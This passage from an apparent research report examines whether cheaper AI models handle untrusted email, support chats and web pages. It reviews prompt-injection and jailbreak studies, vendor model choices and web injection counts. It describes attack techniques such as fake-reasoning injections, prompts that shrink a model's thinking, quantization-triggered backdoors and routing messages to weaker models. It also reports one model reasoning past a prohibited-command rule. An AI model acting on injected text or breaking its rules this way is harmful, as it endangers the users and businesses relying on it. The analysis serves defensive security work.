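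A browsing task was closer to the shop's situation. The model had to answer a question using a web page that contained both the answer and injected instructions to output "COMPROMISED". More thinking cut the attack success rate to zero in most settings. However, an instruction to output a strange word is probably easier to recognise as an attack than a polite request to include some customer records.

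A little more thinking sometimes helped the attacker. When the attacker's goal was to make the model multiply its answer by seven, attacks failed at the lowest levels of thinking, succeeded more often with slightly more, and failed again as thinking increased further. Zaremba and colleagues believe that at the lowest levels the model did too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. A model that thinks very little can therefore look robust because, like some small models, it can't do what the attacker wants.

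Thinking made little difference when the attacker could reword requests for harmful information. The attacking program learned from each failure and often removed any sign of bad intent, until a helpful answer no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. The shop could have the same problem if its instructions don't say who may approve a refund. The model could think for a long time about an email that mentions a manager's approval and still get it wrong.

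Forty human testers also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels in between. When the testers reused successful prompts from other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More thinking evidently made the model harder to jailbreak, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 20 original successes at each level.

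### Smaller open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, extended this work to 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They had the models think for a set length of between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer immediately, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to keep it going. In the injection test, the model had to carry out a main instruction and ignore an unrelated one.

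The model QwQ-32B ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with 100 thinking tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The prompts explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues think that longer thinking helped mainly by letting the models recognise and apply this rule. A shop that leaves the rule out of its prompt might gain less from longer thinking. The test also used a fixed dataset, so it gives little evidence about attackers who adapt. As in OpenAI's experiments, more thinking hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests.

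Longer thinking may add the least robustness to the models that need it most. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation at the time of answering added more robustness to models that were already robust, and that differences in size didn't explain this. Its hypothesis is that thinking helps more when an attacked input resembles the model's training data. If so, a company can't fix a poorly trained model just by letting it think longer, but a developer that trains its cheap model on attacks would also make the model's thinking more useful.

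### Claude models with and without thinking

For its Opus 5 system card, Anthropic ran its coding, computer use and browsing attacks on three models with thinking on and off. The table gives the results without safeguards.

| Test and model | Success per attempt, thinking off | Success per attempt, thinking on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 17.44% | 7.03% | 38 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
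| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.29% | 0.31% | 6 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.41% | 0.56% | 8 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 6.21% | 7.14% | 9 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 6.04% | 2.25% | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.39% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 31.5% | 60 of 129 | 81 of 129 |
| Browsing, Sonnet 5 | 1.01% | 0.93% | 7 of 129 | 9 of 129 |
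| Browsing, Opus 5 | 4.30% | 3.70% | 15 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

For Opus 4.8, thinking cut the success rate of coding attacks by more than half but made browsing attacks much more successful. Chance would rarely produce differences of 15 out of 40 coding scenarios or 21 out of 129 browsing scenarios. Switching off thinking to save money would therefore have made an Opus 4.8 coding agent less robust and a browsing agent more robust. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, attackers succeeded in only one browsing scenario, with or without thinking.

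In computer use, Sonnet 5 did better with thinking than without it, but that result depends on three of the 14 scenarios and could be chance. For Opus 5, the differences are small and go in both directions. This may be because the newer models learned in training to ignore injections without reasoning about them.

None of the three tests closely matches sorting email. The Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic used to compare different developers' models include tool-use scenarios, which are closer, but every model in that test ran with thinking on.

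The replay of attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan competition included versions of Kimi K2 with and without thinking. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the thinking version and 35% against the other. The comparison is slightly unfair to the thinking version, because it was in the competition and the organisers chose some of the attacks for their success against it. The two versions may also differ in training, which could explain part of the gap.

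### How thinking can help and hurt

Thinking lets a model check where an instruction came from. Zaremba and colleagues reproduce an example in which the attacker supplied 22 fake solutions that all gave the answer 42. The model's reasoning included both the possibility of answering 42 to match the pattern and the fact that the pattern came from the block it had been told to ignore. A model that has to answer immediately can't work through such a conflict in writing.

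But a model can also reason its way into breaking a rule. During internal use, Anthropic saw a near-final version of Opus 5 use a command that its instructions prohibited to fetch a web page. In its thinking, the model mentioned the rule, decided that a strict reading would be absurd and concluded that the rule didn't apply. No attacker was involved, but an injected message could supply the same kind of excuse.

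Attackers can also put fake reasoning in their injections. In the 2025 competition, such injections succeeded 4.3% of the time, the highest rate among 27 tactics. Most of the models had thinking switched off, so turning it off isn't a reliable defence against them.

Models handle outside text badly when it gets into their thinking. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted passages about unrelated questions into the thinking of open models. Most of the models recognised such passages as irrelevant when asked to judge them separately, but when the passages appeared in their own thinking, they tended to continue them and did much worse on the original question. Short passages distracted larger models more than smaller ones.

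Yang and colleagues then inserted a harmful question, together with a jailbreak, into the models' thinking. The smallest model in each of three families gave the fewest harmful answers. In one family, DeepSeek's R1-Distill, the effect of size reversed when the attack arrived as ordinary user input. A stranger who emails the shop can't normally write directly into the model's thinking, but some models search the web or run code while they think, which could let outside text into it.

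Longer thinking also creates more text that can leak. If each token has probability p of revealing a secret, the chance that L tokens reveal it is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

For example, if p were one in 10,000, the probability would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked the models' thinking for the injected instructions. As one 14-billion-parameter model's thinking grew longer, the share of cases in which it contained no injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. The model didn't necessarily obey more often, since it may have only discussed the instructions before ignoring them. The leak matters most in a support chat that shows the model's thinking to the customer.

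Attackers may be able to control how much a model thinks. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think much less, which made attacks on it more successful, though the prompt worked less well on the larger o1-preview. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in a typical case, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Operators can watch for unusually short or long thinking, but asking a model to think more doesn't guarantee that it will use the extra thinking well.

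### What thinking costs

The earlier price of $0.0003 for the example email on Haiku 5.5 left out thinking, which customers can't switch off on that model. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) explains that they can only choose an effort setting, from low to max, with medium as the default. He asked for the same drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at each setting. The drawing cost 0.09 cents and took 7 seconds at low effort, compared with 3.38 cents and just over five minutes at max.

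An email would probably need much less thinking than a drawing. The table shows how the price of the shop's example email would change with different amounts of thinking.

| Thinking tokens | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0003 | $0.0060 |
| 500 | $0.0006 | $0.0110 |
| 2,000 | $0.0013 | $0.0260 |
| 16,000 | $0.0083 | $0.1660 |

With about 11,400 thinking tokens, Haiku costs as much as Sonnet without thinking. If Haiku needed the 16,000 tokens that Wu and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, extra thinking would be a more expensive way to gain robustness than using a better model.

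A moderate amount of thinking is much cheaper than an upgrade. Two thousand tokens of thinking add $0.0010 per email. If they lowered the attack success rate by 3 percentage points, they would pay for themselves when a compromise costs more than about $3,300. For the upgrade to Sonnet, that threshold is $19,000. But a current model's attack success rate may already be too low to leave much room for a 3-point drop. Anthropic (2026) reports that when Haiku 5.5 worked with tools, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts in only 4.0% of cases, and the rate for a single attempt must be lower.

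Replacing an old model can reduce successful attacks much more than changing its thinking setting. In Anthropic's coding test with an automated attacker, 58% of attempts succeeded against Haiku 4.5 and fewer than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. In the Opus 5 card, the largest benefit from thinking was for Sonnet 5 in computer use, where it cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 2.7.

Published tests often don't show how robust a model is at the setting a customer uses. Anthropic's summary for Haiku 5.5 doesn't give the effort level, so a shop that sets Haiku to low effort can't tell whether the 4.0% figure applies. The prompt injection results in the Opus 5 card only distinguish between thinking on and off. OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5.6 models at their lowest thinking setting, but used known attacks that almost always fail.

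Operators may also reduce thinking to get faster replies. In live support, customers don't want to wait five minutes for an answer, so an operator might choose low effort even if thinking were free.

A company can change the setting from one message to the next. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more thinking when the stakes are high. The shop could sort all its email at low effort and use 16,000 thinking tokens only for the 5% of messages that might lead to a refund. That would add an average of $0.0004 per email. This arrangement is safe only if the first pass can't issue refunds and an attacker can't cause it to skip the second pass.

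### Quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that each takes fewer bits to store. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on a much cheaper machine. The rounding might make a model easier to manipulate even if it still does its ordinary work well.

*MOMAT* (2026) proposes a jailbreak defence for quantized models, which it describes as especially vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection. It argues that compression distorts how a model represents text, so a reworded attack can look harmless. Models on small devices may also lack the filters that a provider would run on its servers. This is plausible, but experiments on quantization often have not tested messages from strangers.

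*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) studied attackers who change the model's weights directly. At 16 bits, 25 or fewer changes pushed the jailbreak success rate above 80% in three models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. With one 8-bit format, the rate stayed below 65% even after 150 changes. The 4-bit versions were less resistant than the 8-bit ones. Quantization therefore offered some protection against this attack, but an attacker who can only email the shop can't change its model's weights.

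*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared coding models before and after quantization, using prompts altered in several ways, such as translating them into German and back. It challenges the assumption that quantization necessarily makes a model worse. But a model that still writes correct code from a clumsily worded request may not be any better at ignoring an injected instruction.

Quantization can also activate a hidden weakness. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), researchers tampered with models so that they behaved normally at full precision but became easy to jailbreak after quantization. At 4 bits, jailbreaks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The models' general knowledge scores and refusals of harmless requests stayed close to those of the originals, so ordinary tests would have given little warning. A company should therefore test the compressed version it plans to use, particularly if it downloaded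 the model from someone it doesn't know. Because the researchers planted the weakness deliberately, the result doesn't show that quantization normally weakens a model.

The shop can't learn from these results how much more often injected instructions would succeed after ordinary quantization. A direct test would run the same injections on the same model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and measure how well each version does its normal work. Another useful test would compare a larger compressed model with a smaller one, since a company with limited memory might have to choose between them. The Qwen2.5 injection test described earlier comes close to this. Its compressed 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but one pair of models isn't enough to recommend either option.

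### Pruning, distillation and fine-tuning

Pruning makes a model cheaper to run by removing some of its weights. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, so evidence about one method doesn't establish the effect of the other. A company that prunes a model would have to test it with attacks before and after pruning to see whether its robustness changed.

The choice of training text seems to matter a great deal in distillation, as the jailbreak tests by Wang and colleagues suggested. A company that distils a large model using only its answers to ordinary support questions shouldn't assume the small model will inherit the large one's resistance to injection.

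Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of a particular job, could make the model more or less robust. Suppose the shop trains a small model on its old support emails. Most of them show staff doing what a customer asked, and almost none contain an attack, so the model might become more willing to follow instructions in emails. It might also learn to choose from a few standard replies, which would make an unusual instruction less likely to work. The experiments on thinking and quantization can't show which effect would be stronger.

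The shop could find out by running the same attacks on the model before and after fine-tuning. It would need about 750 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 3% to 6%. Running them would be cheap, but writing hundreds of genuinely different attacks would take much more work.

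## Which models read email, support chats and web pages

To find out whether exposed roles get cheaper models, we have to look at which models companies use in those roles. The best evidence would be a company's own count of the messages each model reads. A vendor's statement that its product uses a certain model is also useful, although it may be out of date. A default setting shows which model customers get if they change nothing. A developer's recommendation shows only what the developer would like customers to do. A low price is even weaker evidence, since a model can be cheap enough to read email without anyone using it for that.

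### Customer support agents

Intercom's support agent, Fin, answers customers on behalf of other businesses. Intercom initially chose Fin's models for their quality. According to OpenAI, Intercom found GPT-3.5 too unreliable to use with customers and launched Fin only after GPT-4 came out in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that Intercom later switched to Claude because it resolved the highest share of queries across millions of answers.

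In March 2026, Intercom replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with its own model, Apex 1.0, in nearly all English chat and email conversations. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* calls it the best, fastest and cheapest model for customer service, and says Fin resolves almost 2 million issues a week. Intercom built Apex on an open-weight model that it declined to name. It told VentureBeat that the model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and VentureBeat reported that running it costs about a fifth as much as running a frontier model.

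This is good evidence that one very exposed role moved to a cheaper model, but it doesn't show that the new model is weaker. In Intercom's own tests, Apex resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other published comparisons cover speed, cost and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), so they don't measure whether Apex is easier to manipulate than Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 was also an older model, since Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

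Intercom is a rare case where a company's model choices for exposed and sheltered roles can be compared. Its engineers make heavy use of Claude Code, a coding tool from the leading developer Anthropic, while the company runs its own cheaper model on messages from strangers. But coding is harder than most customer questions, and that alone could explain the difference.

Apex is one of nine models inside Fin. Intercom, which now calls itself Fin, describes small models that detect the customer's language, summarise the problem, interpret feedback and decide when to call a human. The summariser has 14 billion parameters. The feedback and escalation models use ModernBERT, a compact design that sorts text into categories. These models also read the customer's words, so Apex is not the only exposed model.

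A version called Apex for Procedures, which is not the smallest model, does the most privileged work. It follows a business's rules through complex requests and decides what Fin does next. The company reports that in testing it produced 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5.

Decagon, a competitor, is a clearer case of small models in an exposed role. In *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise* (2026), its chief executive, Jesse Zhang, writes that the company runs about 90% of its workloads on open models, mostly small ones fine-tuned for customer service. Decagon's agents handled tens of millions of interactions in a year, according to Together AI, which hosts them. However, the open models may not handle 90% of its messages, and Zhang doesn't say which models handle the remaining 10% of workloads or what those models can do.

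Other vendors give less detail. Sierra's agents can authenticate callers and process returns, and Sierra's *Constellation of models* says they combine more than 15 frontier, open-weight and proprietary models, without naming any. In one feature list, Zendesk names OpenAI as the vendor for classifying tickets and writing automatic replies but doesn't name the model. OpenAI's current list prices for Luna and Astra differ by a factor of 100, so the vendor's name gives almost no indication of the model's tier.

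Zendesk uses several vendors and, for each feature, picks the model with the best mix of quality, latency (the delay before an answer) and cost, according to Pratapani's *How Zendesk ensures you always get the best LLM for the job*. Some features use a frontier model and others use one that Zendesk trained on its own data. Zendesk also worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 for customer support, so a company that considers cost can still try a flagship model in an exposed role.

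### What spending figures hide

Zhang also cites a finding that open models received 11% of what businesses in general spent on language models, down from 19% a year earlier. Spending is a poor measure of which models read the most text, so the drop may not mean that companies are moving to stronger models. If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed models, 11% of the spending would buy about 55% of the tokens. A price cut can also lower a cheap model's share of spending while the model reads a larger share of the text.

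Token counts would avoid this problem, but a total doesn't distinguish a million tokens of customer email from a million tokens of the company's own code. Usage data can test the claim only if someone has also recorded where the text came from.

According to Zhang, the figure is 11% because most business uses of AI are new. Companies start with the smartest model they can get because they don't yet know what the job involves. Once they know the usual inputs and likely failures, they replace it with a small model trained for that job. High-volume support work reached this stage early. If he is right, busy exposed roles will get small models sooner than most sheltered ones because companies understand those roles better. But a company can't learn much from the usual inputs about how its small model will handle an attack.

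### Default settings

Some default models are old rather than cheap. In September 2026, Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, defaulted to a managed mix of models "currently including GPT-4o", according to Salesforce's *Supported Models*. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Customers could change the setting to GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8.

GPT-4o is also the default for US government customers in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. According to *Choose the right GPT model for your AI agent*, the chatbot builder CustomGPT.ai gives Standard customers GPT-4o, and Premium customers can also pick the smaller GPT-4o mini for faster replies. Premium customers pay more for the option of using the weaker model, so they can't be choosing it to lower their own bills.

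In most of the Claude tests, a model's age predicted weakness better than its price did, so a two-year-old flagship may be a worse choice for reading email than a new budget model. Saving on tokens is an unlikely reason to keep GPT-4o, since Salesforce also offers the cheaper GPT-4o mini and Luna. The work of changing models is a more likely reason. Salesforce advises customers to update and test each part of an application when they move to a replacement.

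Official documentation can misstate which model a product uses. Salesforce describes one Agentforce option as running on Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the same document, it redirects Sonnet 4 requests to Sonnet 4.6. A survey that relied on the description would record the wrong generation.

Shipsy, a logistics software company, is more direct about cost. Its agent templates default to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Shipsy's *Models* calls "cost-optimized for high-volume logistics". Customers can switch models with only a configuration change, but those who keep the default get a cheap model from an older generation.

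GitLab, which hosts software projects, chose a more expensive default. Most of its agents use Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to GitLab's *Agent Platform AI models*. On a public project, strangers can write the bug reports and code that the agents read. However, GitLab's default Lite code reviews can't use its strongest model, Opus 5.5, which is available for Standard reviews, a feature still in beta.

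### How developers market cheap models

Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as "built for high-volume work like summarization, subagents, and browser use". A subagent is a model that handles one part of a larger job for another model. Browser use means reading pages that anyone could have written and then clicking or typing, so it combines high exposure with some privilege. Anthropic suggests Haiku for filling in forms, entering data and moving information between applications.

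This recommendation covers the kind of work in which Haiku 5.5 is weakest. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts in 24.4% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, compared with 4.0% when it used tools. The lower figure may be a better estimate for browser agents that read a page's text instead of looking at screenshots.

Companies that followed similar advice a year earlier may be much more vulnerable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* promoted the model for customer service agents and said it made Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, faster. Across the whole benchmark, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts in 83.2% of cases against Haiku 4.5, compared with 7.1% against Haiku 5.5. Salesforce still lists Haiku 4.5 and sends requests for the even older Claude 3 Haiku to it.

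Recommendations sometimes contain hints about which models customers actually use. An older version of Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to sorting support requests, says that many customers have found Claude 3 Haiku ideal for the job. "Many" could mean dozens or thousands, and a developer has little reason to mention disappointed customers.

For content moderation, which involves reading untrusted posts, Anthropic recommends the cheaper Haiku 5.5 "if costs are a concern". Its example is a social network with a billion posts a month. At 100 characters each, the posts contain about 28.6 billion tokens. Reading them costs $2,860 on Haiku 5.5 and $57,200 on Sonnet 5.5, excluding instructions and answers.

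People are more likely to want to mislead a model that moderates posts than one that reads email. Most people who email the shop have no reason to mislead the model, but anyone who posts forbidden material benefits if the moderator labels it harmless, so the share of hostile messages could be far above one in 100,000. The damage per message is limited if the model can only attach labels, though a wrong label may matter a great deal when the readers are children. Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations* describes an education company that uses Claude to check 8 to 10 million student messages a month.

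Bots that sort bug reports may be the next to use Haiku 5.5. Asana, which makes project management software, tried the model in an agent whose jobs include triaging bugs. In a statement that Pogorelec quotes, an Asana engineer said it finished tasks with over 30% less delay than the model the company was using. The engineer did not say in the statement that Asana switched after the trial.

The table puts these records together. "Former flagship" means a model that was its developer's main one at release.

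| Role | Product | Model on record | Tier | Date | Privilege | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat and email | Fin | Apex | Own model, about a fifth of frontier cost | March 2026 | Answers customers, with a separate model for procedures | Vendor's statement, with share of conversations |
| Support chat, email and voice | Decagon | Fine-tuned open models | Mostly small | July 2026 | Carries out clients' workflows | Vendor's statement, with share of workloads |
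| Support | Sierra | More than 15, unnamed | Mixed | Undated | Authenticates callers, processes returns | Vendor's statement |
| Support tickets | Zendesk | Several vendors' models and its own | Mixed | January 2026 | Classifies tickets, writes replies | Vendor's statement |
| Support and other business agents | Agentforce | Mix including GPT-4o | Former flagship | September 2026 | Depends on the agent | Default setting |
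| Business agents for US government | Copilot Studio | GPT-4o | Former flagship | Undated | Depends on the agent | Default setting |
| Logistics agents | Shipsy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cheap | Undated | Depends on the workflow | Default setting |
| Code and bug reports | GitLab | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Middle | Late 2026 | Depends on the agent | Default setting |
| Web browsing | Claude for Chrome | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cheapest | October 2025 | Acts on web pages | Developer's promotion |
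| Content moderation | None named | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cheapest | Late 2026 | Labels posts | Developer's recommendation |
| Bug triage | Asana AI Teammates | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cheapest | October 2026 | Sorts bugs, sets up projects | Customer's trial |

The cheapest Claude tier appears only in the three rows with the weakest evidence. Vendors that state a default more often name a former flagship or a mid-priced model, with Shipsy as the exception. Decagon is the strongest example of small models reading strangers' messages at scale.

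These companies are not a representative sample. Support vendors write about their models because they compete on them, and they have more reason to publicise a successful model than a neglected one. A shop that connected its inbox to the cheapest model would have no reason to tell anyone, so the real share of cheap models in exposed roles could easily be higher than the table shows.

### Routing

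Many of these products use several models, so they need a way to choose which one handles each message. Agentforce first sorts each request and passes it to a subagent, such as one for reservations. In an example from Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script*, the reservations subagent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the other subagents use Claude Haiku 4.5. Some templates, including the one for customer service, sort requests with a classifier that Salesforce developed. Salesforce recommends it because it is faster and more accurate at sorting than other models.

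The classifier may be the most exposed model in the system, because it reads every request. It also has very little privilege, since its only tool hands the conversation to a subagent. An attacker who manipulates the classifier can't use it to issue a refund, but may be able to control which model reads the message next and which tools that model has.

Whoever writes a message can influence which model reads it, because the router bases its decision on the message. An average attack success rate can therefore understate the risk. Suppose a system sends 80% of messages to a strong model that attackers manipulate in 0.2% of attempts, and the rest to a cheap one that they manipulate in 3%. Weighted by share of messages, the success rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.76%. An attacker who can reliably get a message to the cheap model succeeds in 3% of attempts, about four times as often. Paying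 for a strong model on most messages helps little against that attacker, unless the cheap model lacks the tools the attacker needs.

Routing can also change without anyone intending it. When one of Sierra's providers has problems, Sierra's system automatically moves traffic to models that Sierra considers equivalent. Zendesk does something similar. Models that answer customers equally well may not be equally robust, so a company has to test the backup models too.

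The record can also miss models that run as subagents. Anthropic suggests having a more capable model plan a job and hand parts of it to Haiku. If one of those parts is reading a web page, Haiku reads the untrusted text first, even though the product's description may name only the more capable model. That model is still exposed through whatever Haiku passes back.

### When the vendor charges per resolved case

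The claim assumes that the company choosing the model wants to save on tokens. But vendors that charge for results have a reason to want a better model. Intercom's AI agent Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, with at most one charge per conversation, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom interviewee says Intercom now carries much of the risk because it earns less when Fin performs badly.

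To compare that fee with a token bill, suppose that a conversation takes six model calls, each of which reads 5,000 tokens and writes 200. VentureBeat puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67%, so the vendor pays for about one and a half conversations per fee. At list prices without caching, the bill would be:

| Model | Tokens per conversation | Tokens per resolution | Share of the $0.99 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
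| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.004 | $0.005 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.072 | $0.107 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.144 | $0.215 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.288 | $0.430 | 43% |

Moving from Haiku to Sonnet would cost the vendor about ten cents more per resolution. The vendor could afford it, but at 2 million resolutions a week, that comes to about $10 million a year. Fin's yearly revenue was close to $100 million when Apex launched.

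A better model could earn some of this back by resolving more cases. Sonnet adds $0.068 to the cost of a conversation, so it would have to raise the resolution rate by 6.9 percentage points ($0.068 ÷ $0.99) to pay for itself. In Intercom's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 differed by only 1.5 points. Rijo reports that cached input for Sonnet 5.5 now costs $0.10 per million tokens. If 80% of the input is read from the cache, the required improvement falls to about 2.5 points, ignoring the charge for storing the text.

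Charging per result therefore weakens the pressure to use a cheap model but doesn't remove it, because the vendor still keeps whatever it saves on tokens. Intercom left its price at $0.99 when it replaced Sonnet 4 with the much cheaper Apex, so the direct saving went to Intercom rather than its customers.

The vendor could also earn the fee when an attack succeeds. Fin counts a resolution when the customer asks for no further help after its last answer. Someone who has just talked the agent into a fraudulent refund has no reason to ask for more help, so the conversation could count as a resolution and earn the vendor $0.99. Vendors competing on resolution rates have a strong reason to improve their models' answers, but only a weak one to make the models harder to manipulate.

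### OpenClaw's warning

OpenClaw users choose their own models and pay for the tokens. They can connect an agent to Gmail so that each incoming email starts a new session. OpenClaw warns that these sessions keep the conversations separate but leave the agent with its usual tools and file permissions. A user who connects a cheap model this way gives it high exposure and often high privilege.

The documentation recommends the latest, best-tier models for any bot that can run tools or access files. It allows smaller models for private chat assistants with trusted input and no tools. For users who insist on a small model in a riskier role, it recommends read-only tools, strict limits on file access and a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent's actions can do less damage). This advice is sensible because it considers both the model's exposure to untrusted input and what the model is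 allowed to do.

OpenClaw's evidence on model tiers is weaker than its wording suggests. It supports its advice with the 2025 Gray Swan results and adds that smaller or older models are "markedly easier to steer", but Haiku 4.5 did only slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 in that competition. Anthropic's later test better supports the claim about older models, because it found a much larger difference between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

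The warning suggests that OpenClaw's maintainers think enough people connect weak models to inboxes to justify a warning. It could have followed a handful of cases or thousands, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. It also doesn't show how many users take the advice and choose a stronger model, and those users would be evidence against the claim.

OpenClaw's advice conflicts with Anthropic's marketing of Haiku for live support and browser use, and other guides don't help a buyer decide between the two positions. Salesforce's guide to choosing a model lists capabilities, cost, quality and speed, but doesn't list resistance to manipulation separately.

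### Cost, speed and privacy as motives

Some companies do give cost as their reason for using a small model, as Shipsy does for its default model. Fin says that its summariser costs 12.5% less than frontier models and that its feedback model matches a large model's accuracy "at a fraction of the cost". Both Fin models do supporting jobs and don't write the answers customers receive.

For live conversations, vendors talk more about speed. Fin uses a lighter version of Apex for phone calls, and its escalation model is half a second faster than a large language model. Intercom first planned to use a reasoning model for tasks such as refunds in Fin, but chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after finding that it was reliable enough on its own and answered faster. Sierra also chooses faster models for simple tasks in voice calls.

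Zhang writes that cost was not why Decagon moved to open models, and he calls the savings "real but secondary". He says customers won't use an agent that takes eight seconds per reply, and that leading developers don't let Decagon fine-tune their models in the way it needs.

Together AI's account of the same company gives cost a larger role. Decagon cut its cost per turn of conversation nearly sixfold compared with closed models such as GPT-5 mini, and Together AI says this made round-the-clock voice service viable at scale. GPT-5 mini is already a budget model, so if it was too expensive to run all day, a flagship was probably never an option. Both accounts come from interested parties. Together AI sells cheap hosting, and a chief executive is unlikely to tell customers that he chose their support model to save money. Decagon lists reasoning, latency and cost efficiency as its criteria,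 which seems the most believable explanation.

Speed and cost are also hard to separate, because a company can pay to make a large model faster. Rijo reports that Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's fastest model at standard speed, but slower than the Opus models in their Fast Mode. Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much as Haiku even at standard speed. A company that picks Haiku for its speed may therefore also be deciding, perhaps without thinking about it, not to pay for a fast Opus.

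Companies can speed up replies in other ways. Decagon moved most of its voice work to newer Nvidia hardware and used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a larger one checks them. The customer gets a quicker reply, and the larger model still determines the answer.

Privacy explains only part of the pattern. Salesforce runs Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.8, inside its own security boundary, so its customers can keep their data there without choosing a small model. Zhang calls his clients' comfort with self-hosted models a "nice side effect, not the reason". But a model that runs on a phone or laptop has to fit in the device's memory, so a company that wants to summarise email without sending it to a server needs a small model, even if a larger one would cost nothing to run.

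## Attacks found on the web, in inboxes and in products

Decagon's small models and Agentforce's older ones read messages from strangers every day. The harm depends on how many of those strangers attack and whether a better model would have resisted. Researchers have counted injections on web pages and in CVs, and security companies have described injections in email. Other researchers have shown they could make commercial products leak data.

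### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches, but tutorials and news stories contain the same phrases, so the researchers reviewed the matches and found that fewer than half were real injections. They added 3,312 more injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. The additions show what injections look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers found them by searching for keywords.

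The 12,075 injections in the archive came from only 285 sites. The sites' own operators wrote 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in content that sites host for others, such as job adverts, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts.

Few of the injections would worry the shop. More than half of the full collection were meant to disrupt any model that read the page, mostly by making it produce nonsense. About a quarter were instructions not to reuse the page's content, and a fifth were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and 157 were meant to make a model run harmful commands. Those two groups appeared on at most 151 pages, or about one page for every eight million addresses searched, but their main targets were customer support agents.

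These figures are lower bounds because a keyword search misses injections in images, in most other languages and behind login pages. It could also miss injections that a site shows only to visitors it detects as AI agents.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at theft or destruction looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so a small number of pages could account for the rise. At that pace, malicious injections would triple in a year, but if they started at one per eight million pages, there would still be fewer than one per two million.

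### How models responded to real injections

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They took 100 different injections, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model was given every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials.

| Models | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
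| Small, up to 8 billion parameters (3 models) | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, up to 70 billion (5 models) | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70 billion or more (3 models) | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed commercial, size unpublished (2 models) | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

The small models were the easiest to manipulate. Many trials failed because the page was too long for the model. Leaving out those trials raises the rate at which small models followed the injection to 5.0% and barely changes the rates for the other groups. On plain text, where fewer than 1% of trials failed, small models also followed the injection more often, at 8.0% compared with 2.4 to 3.4% for the other groups.

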